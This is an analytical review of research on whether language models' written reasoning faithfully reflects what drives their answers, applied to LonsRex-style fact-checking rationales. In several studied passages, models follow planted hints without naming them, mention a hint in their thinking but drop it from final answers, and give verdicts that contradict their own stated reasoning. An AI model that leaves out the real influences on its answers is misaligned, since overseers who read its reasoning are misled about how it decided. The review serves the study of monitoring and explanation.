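If the generator scores its own rationale, no step states the verdict, and the gaps don't distort the scores, then a high Δ shows that the verdict depends on the step. It doesn't show that the rationale includes everything that influenced the verdict.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is *unsound* if it cites something that had no effect on the answer, and *incomplete* if it omits something that did. Step deletion can help detect unsound explanations but not incomplete ones, because a program can't delete a step that the model never wrote.

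Their example of an incomplete explanation comes from an earlier study of GPT-3.5. The model had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations mentioned traits and skills more than 80% of the time and age more than 60% of the time, but never gave gender as a reason.

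A fact-checking model might react in the same way to a news outlet's name or a speaker's politics. It could then write ten accurate remarks about the article's figures, each with a positive Δ, without mentioning the outlet.

*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, also requires consistency, which deletion scores don't measure. It counts reasoning as faithful only if inserted counterfactual reasoning influences what the model writes next and the output keeps a consistent stance or explains any change in stance. A rationale that lists nine details as accurate and then concludes "fake" without giving a reason would fail the consistency requirement, no matter how large its Δ values were.

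### Hint tests

The standard test for influences that a model's reasoning omits is to ask a question with and without a hint. Researchers select the cases in which the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, then count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in reasoning tasks and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues truncated, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models, and found that its effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on newer reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer,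 so length does not indicate that the reasoning is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The rate was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people and 35.5% for hints that appealed to its tendency to be consistent.

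Part of this variation comes from the measurement. Young reports that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For the hints about agreeing with people, two of the classifiers matched each other barely more often than chance would predict.

The most relevant result for fact-checking may be that a keyword search found the acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of the answers they then wrote. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but they may just leave it out because the answer is shorter. Either way, a reader who sees only the final explanation would usually not learn about the hint, and scoring the steps of that explanation would not reveal it.

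Smaller models scored lower for mentioning the hint in Luo and colleagues' tests. On a scale from 0 to 1 that corrects for answers that changed by chance, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.225 and Gemma-4-12B scored 0.120. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion lowered these scores to 0.019 and 0. When the hint still changed an answer, the models almost never mentioned it.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped another model predict how the first model would answer a related question. The explanations made the predictions slightly worse on average. The score was −0.083 for Qwen, which could be due to chance, and −0.190 for Gemma, which probably was not.

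### Can a rationale be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests count an incomplete explanation as unfaithful. A short text can't list everything that affects a network's output, so they argue that researchers should also check whether what it does include affected the output.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with three to eight billion parameters on science and general-knowledge questions. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata, and black squares marking an answer. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the rationales were unfaithful in every combination of model, dataset and hint. They then replaced these rationales with "...". The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many combinations, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. Many of the rationales therefore affected the answer, although a majority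 usually did not.

To find out whether the models could mention the hint at all, the researchers generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 with 16 responses for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra responses hardly raised the chance for the metadata or black-square hints.

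The figure of 0.9 counts questions where at least one of 16 responses mentions the hint, so it can be much higher than the share of individual responses that do. If a model mentions the hint in a given response with probability $p$, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is already 0.9 when $p$ is 13%. If all the questions were alike, 87% of Gemma's rationales could omit the hint and still produce this result. The experiment shows that the model can name the influence, but a reader of a fact-check normally sees only one rationale, which may not mention the hint.

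Zaman and Srivastava also report that a hint can lead a model to the hinted answer by changing its rationale, even when the rationale never mentions the hint. This is a reasonable argument against calling the rationale irrelevant. It is also a reason for caution about step scores, because every step in such a rationale could have a high Δ while the reader remains unaware of the hint. The two sides mostly agree about what the models do and disagree about whether to call it "unfaithful".

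Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They recommend that researchers keep using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but check its faithfulness separately before presenting it as an explanation of how a model works.

A cue can leave the reasoning steps with little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 descriptions of real-life conflicts in which people strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. This judgement has two possible outcomes, so it is closer to a verdict than a mathematics problem is. A cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong raised the model's agreement with that view from 37% to 95%. Without the cue, 58% of the responses had at least one step that changed the chance of the final answer by 10 percentage points or more. With the cue, only 15% did, because the answer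 was usually settled from the start. When the answer was already settled, even a step that openly discussed the cue would have had almost no effect.

### Making a model unlearn a step

Tutek, Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model instead of the text. They train the model until it is much less likely to produce a particular step, while a penalty keeps the rest of its behaviour close to the original. They then ask the model the question again and have it answer without any reasoning. If the answer changes, they conclude that the model relied on the information in that step.

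This avoids both the gap and answer leakage, since the model reads no rationale. It also has to use the generator's own weights. The test has another advantage for claims that a model checks from memory, as in LonsRex. If the model already knows the tower's date, deletion gives $e_1$ a score near zero. But if the model unlearns the date and its verdict changes, the step did reflect something the model relied on.

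The main danger is that the training damages other knowledge. Tutek and colleagues report that the model unlearned the step, while its other answers and its scores on the MMLU exam questions stayed largely unchanged.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to rationales that had failed the hint test. For every dataset and hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B rationales they could evaluate contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar, with one exception. Gemma-3-4b-it scored lower on this test but higher on the one that replaces the text with "...". The two tests measure different things, so a model can depend on the text in its context without depending much on the same information in its weights.

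Two details of the test may inflate the figures. It covers only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It also counts a rationale as faithful if any one step influences the answer, so longer rationales have more chances to pass. If side effects of the training changed the answer 3% of the time for each step, a ten-step rationale would pass by accident in about $1-0.97^{10}$, or 26%, of cases.

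Each step needs its own training run, so the test is impractical for the millions of steps in the correct rationales behind LonsRex. It would be practical on a sample of a few hundred steps, to check whether those with a high Δ are also the ones that change the verdict when unlearned.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

If people or models could recognise influential steps by reading them, much of this measurement would be unnecessary. Du and colleagues tested whether models can. They took 180 mathematics problems from six collections, generated ten solutions to each with small Qwen3 models, and ran 50 rollouts at every step. They counted a step as important if there was at least a 95% chance that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of the steps in Qwen3-1.7B's solutions met this standard.

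Du and colleagues then asked larger models to judge the steps from the text alone. They scored these judges by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high if a judge ranks the important steps above the rest. A random ranking scores about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the rollouts contain random error, so the researchers estimated the highest score a judge could be expected to reach. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, beat random ranking but scored between a ninth and a sixth of that ceiling.

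Training the judges on measured examples helped much more with wrong solutions than with right ones:

| Judges after training | Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.07–0.10 | 0.18–0.32 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Share of the top-ranked 0.5% of steps that were important | 8–29% | 55–72% |

Some of the success with wrong solutions may come from steps that announce an answer, which are easy to spot. In correct solutions, larger judges were hardly better than small ones after training. The wording of a step seems to contain little information about whether the step mattered.

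Another of their results helps to explain the difference. When Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode, 61% of its responses were more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without that mode. Wrong answers were settled that early much less often (12% with thinking and 1–3% without). In these tests, the written reasoning was therefore more likely to have shaped a wrong answer than a right one. LonsRex discards every rationale with a wrong verdict, so if the same is true of fact-checking, it measures only the rationales whose steps are less likely to have influenced the generator.

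These results also limit what a model's ratings of a rationale can show. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-A22B rate how misleading, informative and readable their finished rationales were. A rationale could score well on all three without reflecting how the model reached its verdict.

A detector may do better if it can examine the model's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates that activity into words at successive layers and stages of the reasoning, and trains a simple classifier to separate faithful from unfaithful examples. Its detector, VERITAS, averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 across five datasets, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. A model judging only the text averaged 0.575, and a method based on perplexity, which also underlies Δ, averaged 0.547. That method may not use perplexity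 in the same way as LonsRex.

One of the five datasets, TruthfulQA, contains questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, so it is fairly close to fact-checking. On this dataset, a version of VERITAS scored 0.764 and the judge scored 0.571. Asking for the answer before the reasoning was complete scored 0.722, so a test that takes little compute gave most of the improvement over the judge.

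### The nearest evidence from fact-checking

All the tests so far used mathematics, exam questions, everyday judgements or general knowledge. Searches found no faithfulness test on rationales that a language model wrote while checking a claim. The closest experiments, such as the evidence deletions by Deng and colleagues, test how a model responds to evidence.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) used FEVER to test whether GPT-2, a small model, uses the evidence or relies on the wording of the claim. They trained it on 50,000 examples, each with evidence, a claim and a label. At test time they kept the claim but replaced the evidence with a passage that made a different label correct. A simple classifier predicted the label from the model's internal activity.

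When the classifier used only activity at the evidence words, it was right 44% of the time. It matched the new evidence in about 46% of swaps and the old label in 23%. When it could use activity at the claim, its accuracy rose to about 84%, but it matched the old label in more of the swaps. Ananthula and Kumarappan conclude that the more accurate version partly relies on the claim's wording.

A simpler explanation for the low figure is that GPT-2 processes text from left to right. If the evidence comes first, as their description suggests, the model's activity at the evidence can't depend on the claim, so no classifier could reliably tell from that activity whether the evidence supports the claim. Results from their second model, which they trained from scratch, fit this explanation. The output of a classifier using only the activity at the claim matched the swapped evidence in 96% of cases.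 The words of the claim had not changed, so the classifier must have used information about the evidence that the model had carried forward.

The same paper also found wrong explanations alongside correct labels in computer programming. Given a program that sorts a list, the model labelled its speed and memory use correctly, then wrote fluently that it "computes the sum of a list". Across the examples, the explanations gave the right speed only about 18% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. These errors were expected, because the training data deliberately paired programs with mismatched explanations. But the model's internal activity during the explanation predicted the correct labels almost perfectly, which shows that a model can hold the right information while writing an explanation of something else.

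A hint test would be easy to adapt to fact-checking. Researchers could change the name of the outlet above an article, collect the cases in which the verdict changes, and count how many of the new rationales mention the outlet. Because there are only two verdicts, they would need to correct for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 10% of articles when it checks them again, and on 25% when the outlet changes. About 40% of the changes would then have happened without the new outlet, and the rationales for those are correct to leave it out. If 30% of all the new rationales mention the outlet, the corrected rate is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. Scoring the same rationales with the generator would then show whether those that leave out the outlet have lower Δ values than those that mention it.

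## Must a decisive step be true and backed by evidence?

A step can be false and still score as both necessary and sufficient. For example, the altered version of $e_1$ dates the Eiffel Tower to 1887 instead of 1889. A scoring model that doesn't encode the correct date may give "false" the same probabilities as it did with the original step. The step's Δ would then stay at 0.405, and the verdict's probability given only the claim and the altered $e_1$ would stay at 0.85.

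LonsRex discards rationales that reach the wrong verdict, which removes few errors of this kind, because a wrong year will usually still refute a false date. As with numerical corruption, the same error is more likely to change the verdict when the claim is true. Filtering by verdict should therefore remove more false steps from rationales for "real" than from rationales for "fake", though rationales for "real" can still contain errors that don't change the verdict.

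### Right verdict, wrong years

LonsRex-4B's rationale for the coral reef article is an example. The article's opening closely matches *'Very unexpected and extreme'* (Wright, 2024), a Euronews report published on 17 May 2024 about ocean temperatures that could make the current coral bleaching the worst in history. The date fits the range of the dataset, MultiDis, which according to Wang and colleagues contains only claims published after January 2024. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency that runs the Coral Reef Watch programme, counts the bleaching as the fourth global event on record.

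LonsRex-4B placed the article in 2016–2018 instead. Its rationale matches a quotation to the wrong bleaching event, describes Derek Manzello as coordinating Coral Reef Watch in those years, and concludes that the article uses accurate statistics from 2016–2017.

Manzello did not run the programme in 2016–2018. NOAA's *New Coral Reef Watch Director Talks Climate and Corals* (2021) introduced him in September 2021 as the new head, appointed earlier that year. Mark Eakin almost certainly held the post in 2016–2018, since an archived NOAA profile lists him as coordinator from 2005 and NOAA (2021) described him in May 2021 as its recently retired former head.

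The step still reaches the right conclusion, because Manzello did head the programme when the article came out. Only the supporting detail is false. But someone who relied on the rationale to understand the news would think the bleaching happened several years earlier than it did.

The model may have matched the article to the last mass bleaching that its training data covered well. Wang and colleagues chose recent claims so that test items would not appear in the training data. This is a sensible precaution, but a model relying only on that data then has to judge events that the data may barely cover.

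Wang and colleagues give no Δ for these steps, so the effect of the false dates on the verdict is unknown. A researcher could test it by replacing "2016–2018" with "since 2021" and checking whether the probability of "real" changes. If the scoring model also has little information about 2024, the false dates might even increase its confidence in the verdict more than the correct dates would, and correcting them would then lower the step's Δ.

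Their ratings of finished rationales might not reveal the error either. Their misleadingness rating depends on how well a rationale agrees with the correct label, and their informativeness rating on whether it adds knowledge beyond the claim. A rationale with a false date that supports the correct label could do well on both.

### Enough for the model or enough for the claim?

In fact-checking, "sufficient" can describe either reasoning steps that lead a particular model to a verdict or evidence that would let a careful reader settle a claim without outside knowledge.

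Suppose a search for the tower claim returns a passage stating only that the tower is in Paris and is named after Gustave Eiffel. A model that has memorized the date can still write $e_1$ and answer "false". Its steps are then sufficient for the verdict, even though the passage doesn't contain enough evidence to judge the claim.

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether models detect such gaps. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are far smaller than today's language models, on the FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC datasets. HoVer's claims need two to four sentences from different Wikipedia articles, and VitaminC uses factual edits to Wikipedia. They tested only claims that all three models had classified correctly with the full evidence.

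A program then removed a whole evidence sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, a number, an adjective or a subordinate clause. It used grammatical analysis to choose parts whose removal would leave a fluent sentence, which avoids some of the disruption that deleting a step can cause. One claim was that Celine Dion's album *Unison* originally came out on Atlantic Records. After the removal, the evidence gave only the release date, but BERT still answered "supported".

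Three annotators judged whether the remaining evidence was enough, without using outside knowledge. Atanasova and colleagues gave them equal numbers of cases from three groups:

| Models' judgement of the remaining evidence | Cases | Cases people judged insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| All three: enough | 1,000 | 430 |
| Models disagreed | 1,000 | 823 |
| All three: not enough | 1,000 | 972 |

People nearly always agreed when all three models reported a gap, but when all three reported none, people found something important missing in 43% of cases. That figure is not the models' overall error rate, because the researchers fixed the size of each group.

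The models had more trouble with missing sentences than with missing phrases. In the first group, people judged the evidence insufficient in 275 of the 400 cases where the program had removed a whole sentence (69%), and in 155 of the 600 where it had removed part of one (26%). HoVer was the hardest dataset. People judged its evidence insufficient in 156 of 200 sentence removals, probably because its claims require the model to connect facts from several sentences.

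The type of phrase removed also mattered, with the models detecting 63% of the gaps left by dates but only 21% of those left by adverbs. For example, one claim is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" the screenplay of *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it. Evidence missing an adverb looks almost the same as the claim, which may be why the models often missed the gap.

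Some models sometimes reached a verdict without evidence. Given only the claim, BERT trained on HoVer failed to predict that information was missing in 36% of the test cases. On FEVER and VitaminC, the share was below 4% for all three models.

Training on examples with missing evidence raised BERT's F1 score for judging sufficiency on HoVer from 58 to 75, and its score on the ordinary test by about one point. LonsRex can't train models to judge sufficiency in its current form, because its models are given no evidence and have to answer either "real" or "fake".

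### When the evidence is there

A fact-checker can also have sufficient evidence and fail to use it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the search to the final verdict. The claims came from FEVER; FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to be difficult for models; and AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web.

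The system's search component finds passages and selects up to eight. A *judge*, the nine-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, reads them and gives a verdict. The system then checks the judge's reply against fixed rules. For example, a verdict of "refuted" requires at least one passage that the judge itself marked as refuting the claim. If the reply breaks a rule, the system changes the verdict to "not enough information".

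Pavlíček and colleagues ran the system under two conditions. In the first, it searched small collections of evidence that the datasets' annotators had selected. In the second, it searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 web documents.

With the small collections, one search retrieved all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. More elaborate search methods used two to nine times as many model calls but did not consistently improve accuracy.

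The system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those cases the judge gave no verdict, and in the other 18 the rules overturned its verdict.

The rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65%. Most of the harm came from a rule for claims about what someone said, which blocked ten verdicts across the three datasets, seven of them correct. It blocked one of the ten because the program mistook "states" for a verb of speaking in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states".

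Some of the judge's own refusals to accept evidence are harder to call mistakes. For example, the annotators accepted that a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film refuted the claim that it was a horror film, but the judge did not. A film can belong to both genres, so whether the evidence is sufficient depends on how much inference the fact-checker allows.

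In five of the 18 overturned cases, the judge's reasoning contradicted its verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. According to the evidence, the holiday honours those contributions, and the judge correctly concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted. But its verdict was "supported", which a rule changed to "not enough information".

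A step can be true, relevant and backed by evidence without determining the verdict. The judge's replies seem to begin with the verdict, so the reasoning may have come too late to influence it. In a separate test where ten judges read identical passages, eight gave at least one verdict that contradicted their own assessment of the passages. There were 27 such verdicts, and in 19 of these cases the judge's assessment supported the right answer.

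With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. For the two Wikipedia datasets, almost the entire loss was on claims whose correct label was "not enough information":

| Correct label (FEVER and FEVER 2.0) | Claims | Correct, small collections | Correct, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported or refuted | 128 | 101 | 101 |
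| Not enough information | 65 | 49 | 14 |

The small collections had nothing about the subjects of 39 of those 65 claims, so the lack of evidence was easy to see. The full collection had related pages, and with it the judge usually answered "supported" or "refuted". This resembles the failure that Atanasova and colleagues found four years earlier. But Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the extra pages settled the claims, so some of the new answers may have been justified.

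The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, accuracy with the full collection was 63% for FEVER and 52% for FEVER 2.0, close to the first results.

### Judging the steps directly

To find false steps, someone has to check the steps themselves. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, describe a system in which a fact-checker comments on a model's reasoning and an editing program removes or rewrites the faulty steps. For a version that works without a person, they wrote three criteria for a good step:

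- *Correctness*: the step is logically sound, and the evidence directly supports it.
- *Speculation*: the step makes no assumption that goes beyond the evidence.
- *Focus*: the step examines the exact claim, or a reading of it that could do at least as much harm.

A separate model scores candidate steps on these criteria, and the program uses the scores to choose how the reasoning continues.

If an encyclopedia passage gives the tower's location and its completion date of 1889, $e_1$ and $e_2$ meet all three criteria. The version of $e_1$ that gives the date as 1887 fails the first. Step $e_3$ ("the sentence names no source") is true but arguably fails the third, since it addresses neither the date nor the place. Without the passage, even the correct $e_1$ fails the first criterion, because no evidence supports it.

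These criteria test whether the evidence supports a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is true. In one of Sahnan and colleagues' examples, a model based its argument on an inauthentic source that professional fact-checkers had cited only to show where the claim was spreading.

A second check comes closer to testing whether a step is true. A language model called an *oracle*, which stands in for the human expert, compares each step with the article that professional fact-checkers published about the claim. It marks a step as incorrect if it contradicts the article's reasoning or speculates beyond the evidence. This works only for claims that professionals have already checked, but it could still be useful for training data. Wang and colleagues collected only claims and labels, so they would first have to find the matching articles.

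Sahnan and colleagues measured how well the model's reasoning agreed with the published articles:

| Method | 987 claims from four fact-checking sites | 172 ambiguous claims from Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Search guided by the step criteria | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Oracle's feedback, with edited steps | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The step criteria helped only slightly. The oracle's feedback helped more, but the oracle had read the same articles the researchers used for scoring, so some of that gain was to be expected.

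In a small trial, two professional fact-checkers and three researchers worked with the system. They reported that the model often treated insufficient retrieved evidence as sufficient and speculated about the missing details. It also confused direct quotations with journalists' paraphrases, an error that a person would notice immediately.

### Combining influence and support

A step's influence on the verdict and its factual support can vary independently. The table assumes that the reader has an encyclopedia passage with the tower's date and exact location:

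| | Evidence supports the step | Evidence contradicts the step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong influence on the verdict | Records give 1889 as the year of completion ($e_1$) | Records give 1887 as the year of completion ($e_1$, altered) |
| Little influence on the verdict | The tower is in Paris ($e_2$) | The tower is in Paris, on the right bank of the Seine ($e_2$, altered) |

Deletion scores separate the two rows, and checking the steps against evidence separates the two columns. Both methods are needed, because deletion scores can be the same for both versions of $e_1$, and checking the facts alone would reject both altered steps without showing how much the verdict depends on each. It depends heavily on one and hardly at all on the other, which gets the riverbank wrong (the tower stands on the left bank).

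The coral reef step about Manzello belongs in the right-hand column because of its dates, but we don't know which row it belongs in. A true step that a model writes from memory doesn't fit in either column until someone finds evidence to compare it with.

A researcher could combine the two kinds of information by measuring what share of the positive influence comes from supported steps. In the original tower rationale, the steps with positive contributions are $e_1$ (0.405) and $e_3$ (0.022). Both are true, so the share is 100%. Changing 1889 to 1887 leaves three of the four steps true, but the supported share of the influence falls to 0.022 out of 0.427, or about 5%. This measure would still have Δ's problem with overlapping steps. If two steps gave the same false date, the measure might count neither error.

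## Does choosing training examples by these scores produce better verifiers?

Wang and colleagues designed their scores for choosing training data. If selecting by score yields better rationales, a small model trained on them should check claims more accurately than one trained on other rationales.

Wang and colleagues collected 316,652 claims, each labelled real or fake, from eleven public datasets. They dropped a claim if its first 100 tokens matched those of another. Three models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, each wrote one rationale per claim, or about 948,000 rationales. The basic filters, which mainly remove rationales with wrong verdicts, left 598,000. They then averaged each rationale's self-attribution and mutual-attribution scores and kept 200,000 rationales.

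They fine-tuned three students on this set: Qwen3-4B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma2-2B-it. Training made six passes over the data, and fifteen passes gave similar results.

Wang and colleagues used four test sets. GossipCop++ has 500 real and 500 fake items, and PolitiFact++ has 194 real and 97 fake. Both also include machine-written items, which they left out. MultiDis has 369 real and 130 fake items, and EUDisinfo has 241 real and 118 fake. Most items in the last three sets are real, so a program that always answered "real" would average 64% accuracy across the four.

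### What the 22.97% means

The abstract reports an accuracy improvement of about 22.97%. This is the average gain, in percentage points, of the three students over chain-of-thought prompting, where the untrained model is told to reason step by step. The gain is measured on the mean of twelve scores: accuracy, F1 for fake items and F1 for real items on each of the four test sets.

| Student | Chain-of-thought prompt | Best prompt tested | After LonsRex training | Gain over chain-of-thought |
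|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.3 | 69.9 | 82.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.8 | 62.9 | 80.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 48.3 | 54.7 | 77.7 | 29.4 |

The average gain is 21.2 points on accuracy alone. The gain on the twelve-figure measure is still large, at 17.6 points, when compared with the best prompt for each student. But chain-of-thought prompting was a weak baseline, with average accuracy of 62.9% for Qwen3-4B and 48.6% for Gemma2-2B, both below the 64% from always answering "real".

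The accuracy and F1 scores also show what changed in Qwen3-4B's verdicts:

| Test set | Fakes caught, before | Fakes caught, after | Real items called fake, before | Real items called fake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 84% | 60% | 69% | 24% |
| PolitiFact++ | 92% | 71% | 39% | 5% |
| MultiDis | 99% | 95% | 55% | 9% |
| EUDisinfo | 95% | 81% | 52% | 13% |

The trained student caught fewer fakes than the untrained model on every test set, but its accuracy rose because it rejected fewer real items. A platform that wanted to miss as few fakes as possible might prefer the untrained model, despite its false alarms.

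The student's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items accepted, also rose from 69.5% to 82.0%, so the student did more than switch to answering "real". Qwen2.5-1.5B started with the opposite lean, toward answering "real". On GossipCop++ it caught 10% of the fakes before training and 70% afterwards, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 33%. Training seems to have corrected the lean each student started with.

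LonsRex-4B also did well against much larger open models. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, which uses chain-of-thought prompts, DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters) averaged 78.2 on the twelve-figure measure. With a plain prompt it averaged 81.5, which reduces LonsRex-4B's lead to 0.6 points, too small a difference to mean much on test sets of this size. LonsRex-4B also scored slightly higher than each of its three generators did with their best prompts (79.4 to 80.7).

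### How much of the gain came from the scores?

Wang and colleagues trained two of the students on other datasets too. The table averages accuracy over the four test sets:

| Training data | Examples | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chain-of-thought prompt) | 0 | 62.9% | 68.9% |
| Labels without rationales | 316,000 | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| Correct rationales by gpt-oss-120b | 180,000 | 66.2% | 64.0% |
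| Correct rationales by Qwen3-235B | 200,000 | 76.0% | 73.3% |
| Correct rationales by Qwen3-Next | 197,000 | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| Correct rationales by Qwen3-32B | 202,000 | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| All correct Qwen3 rationales | 598,000 | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| LonsRex selection | 200,000 | 83.1% | 81.8% |

Training on all the correct rationales, without any step scores, produced about two thirds of the accuracy gain for both student models. Selecting examples with LonsRex added 7.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 4.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

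Even those extra points may not all come from the scores. Qwen3-4B did worse when trained on the full set of 598,000 examples than on either the Qwen3-32B or the Qwen3-Next set, although the full set contains both. The full set is three times as large, so six passes over it meant three times as much training, which may have been too much. The weaker Qwen3-235B rationales may also have lowered the result. A smaller set could therefore have done better regardless of how Wang and colleagues chose it.

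The paper doesn't report the obvious control, a random sample of 200,000 from the same pool. The single-generator sets are the closest substitute because they are about that size. LonsRex beat the best of them by 4.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and beat their average by 5.5 and 5.0 points respectively. Selecting by the scores therefore probably adds around 3 to 5 points, if no other property of the selected rationales explains the difference.

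Filtering training data does not always beat sampling it at random. In *AIM*, Li, Zheng and colleagues compared ways of filtering training data for common-sense questions after corrupting a quarter of it. With Llama-3-8B, a random sample averaged 62.6% over eight tasks, while two established selection methods averaged 61.7% and 61.5%, and their own method averaged 67.3%. With two smaller models, the random sample scored lowest.

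### A selection method with a random control

Zhao, Min and colleagues, in *Beyond Step Pruning*, did include a random control when they tested ISLA, a method that chooses individual steps from worked solutions in mathematics. ISLA scores a step by how much it improves accuracy and how unexpected it is:

$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \big[\text{Acc}(x, s_{\le i}) - \text{Acc}(x, s_{<i})\big] \times \big[-\log p(s_i)\big].$$

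The first factor is the step's advantage, as in Du and colleagues' tests, measured against the correct answer. The second is the step's average negative log-probability per token, which is high when the model would have been unlikely to write the step itself.

The second factor could help with answer leakage by lowering the scores of predictable steps. Suppose $e_1$ (records give 1889) raises accuracy on the Eiffel Tower claim from 0.55 to 0.85 and has an average negative log-probability of 1.2. Its score is $0.30 \times 1.2$, or 0.36. "So the claim is false" might then raise accuracy from 0.85 to 0.99, but the model already assigns that sentence a high probability after $e_1$. If its average negative log-probability is 0.1, its score is only $0.14 \times 0.1$, or 0.014.

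Zhao, Min and colleagues also limit the second factor so that a few very improbable steps don't dominate. As printed, the limit would set that factor to zero for every step, so they presumably apply the limit before reversing the sign.

From a dataset that already included worked solutions, they took 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed in all eight attempts. They used DeepSeek-V3 only to split the solutions into steps. They then trained models to prefer each chosen step to the step the model would have written in its place. These are the average accuracies on six mathematics tests:

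| Training steps | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| All | 38.4% | 45.5% | 53.7% |
| Random sample | 37.7% | 42.6% | 52.0% |
| Chosen by accuracy gain alone | 38.8% | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| Chosen by ISLA | 39.2% | 46.1% | 55.0% |

The samples contained 20% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 12% for the other two. Training the 7B model on random steps produced a gain of 3.4 points, and choosing the steps by score added another 3.0. Without the random sample for comparison, a reader might have credited the scores with the full 6.4-point gain.

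ISLA would be harder to use for fact-checking. It needs good reference solutions, and Wang and colleagues have only labels. It also requires generating answers before and after every step, and because there are only two possible verdicts, many of the answers counted as correct would be lucky guesses.

### Length, class balance and the two scores

The experiments also lack a control set matched for length. The mutual-attribution formula, as printed, favours rationales that cover few perspectives, and those are probably shorter. If training on long rationales makes a student model over-verify, choosing the shortest 200,000 correct rationales might work just as well, without any forward passes for scoring.

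The length of the students' output is only weak evidence on this point. Qwen3-4B wrote 1,155 tokens per claim with chain-of-thought prompting and 677 after training. But Qwen2.5-1.5B improved even though its output grew from 132 tokens to 491. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the selected and rejected rationales.

Class balance could matter even more. Filtering by verdict turns a generator's bias into an imbalance in the training data. On GossipCop++, gpt-oss-120b caught 85% of fake items and accepted 31% of real ones. If it checked 1,000 fake and 1,000 real claims at those rates, the filter would keep 850 "fake" rationales and 310 "real" ones, so 73% of the training set would teach the student to answer "fake". With Qwen3-235B's rates on the same test set, the share would be 53%.

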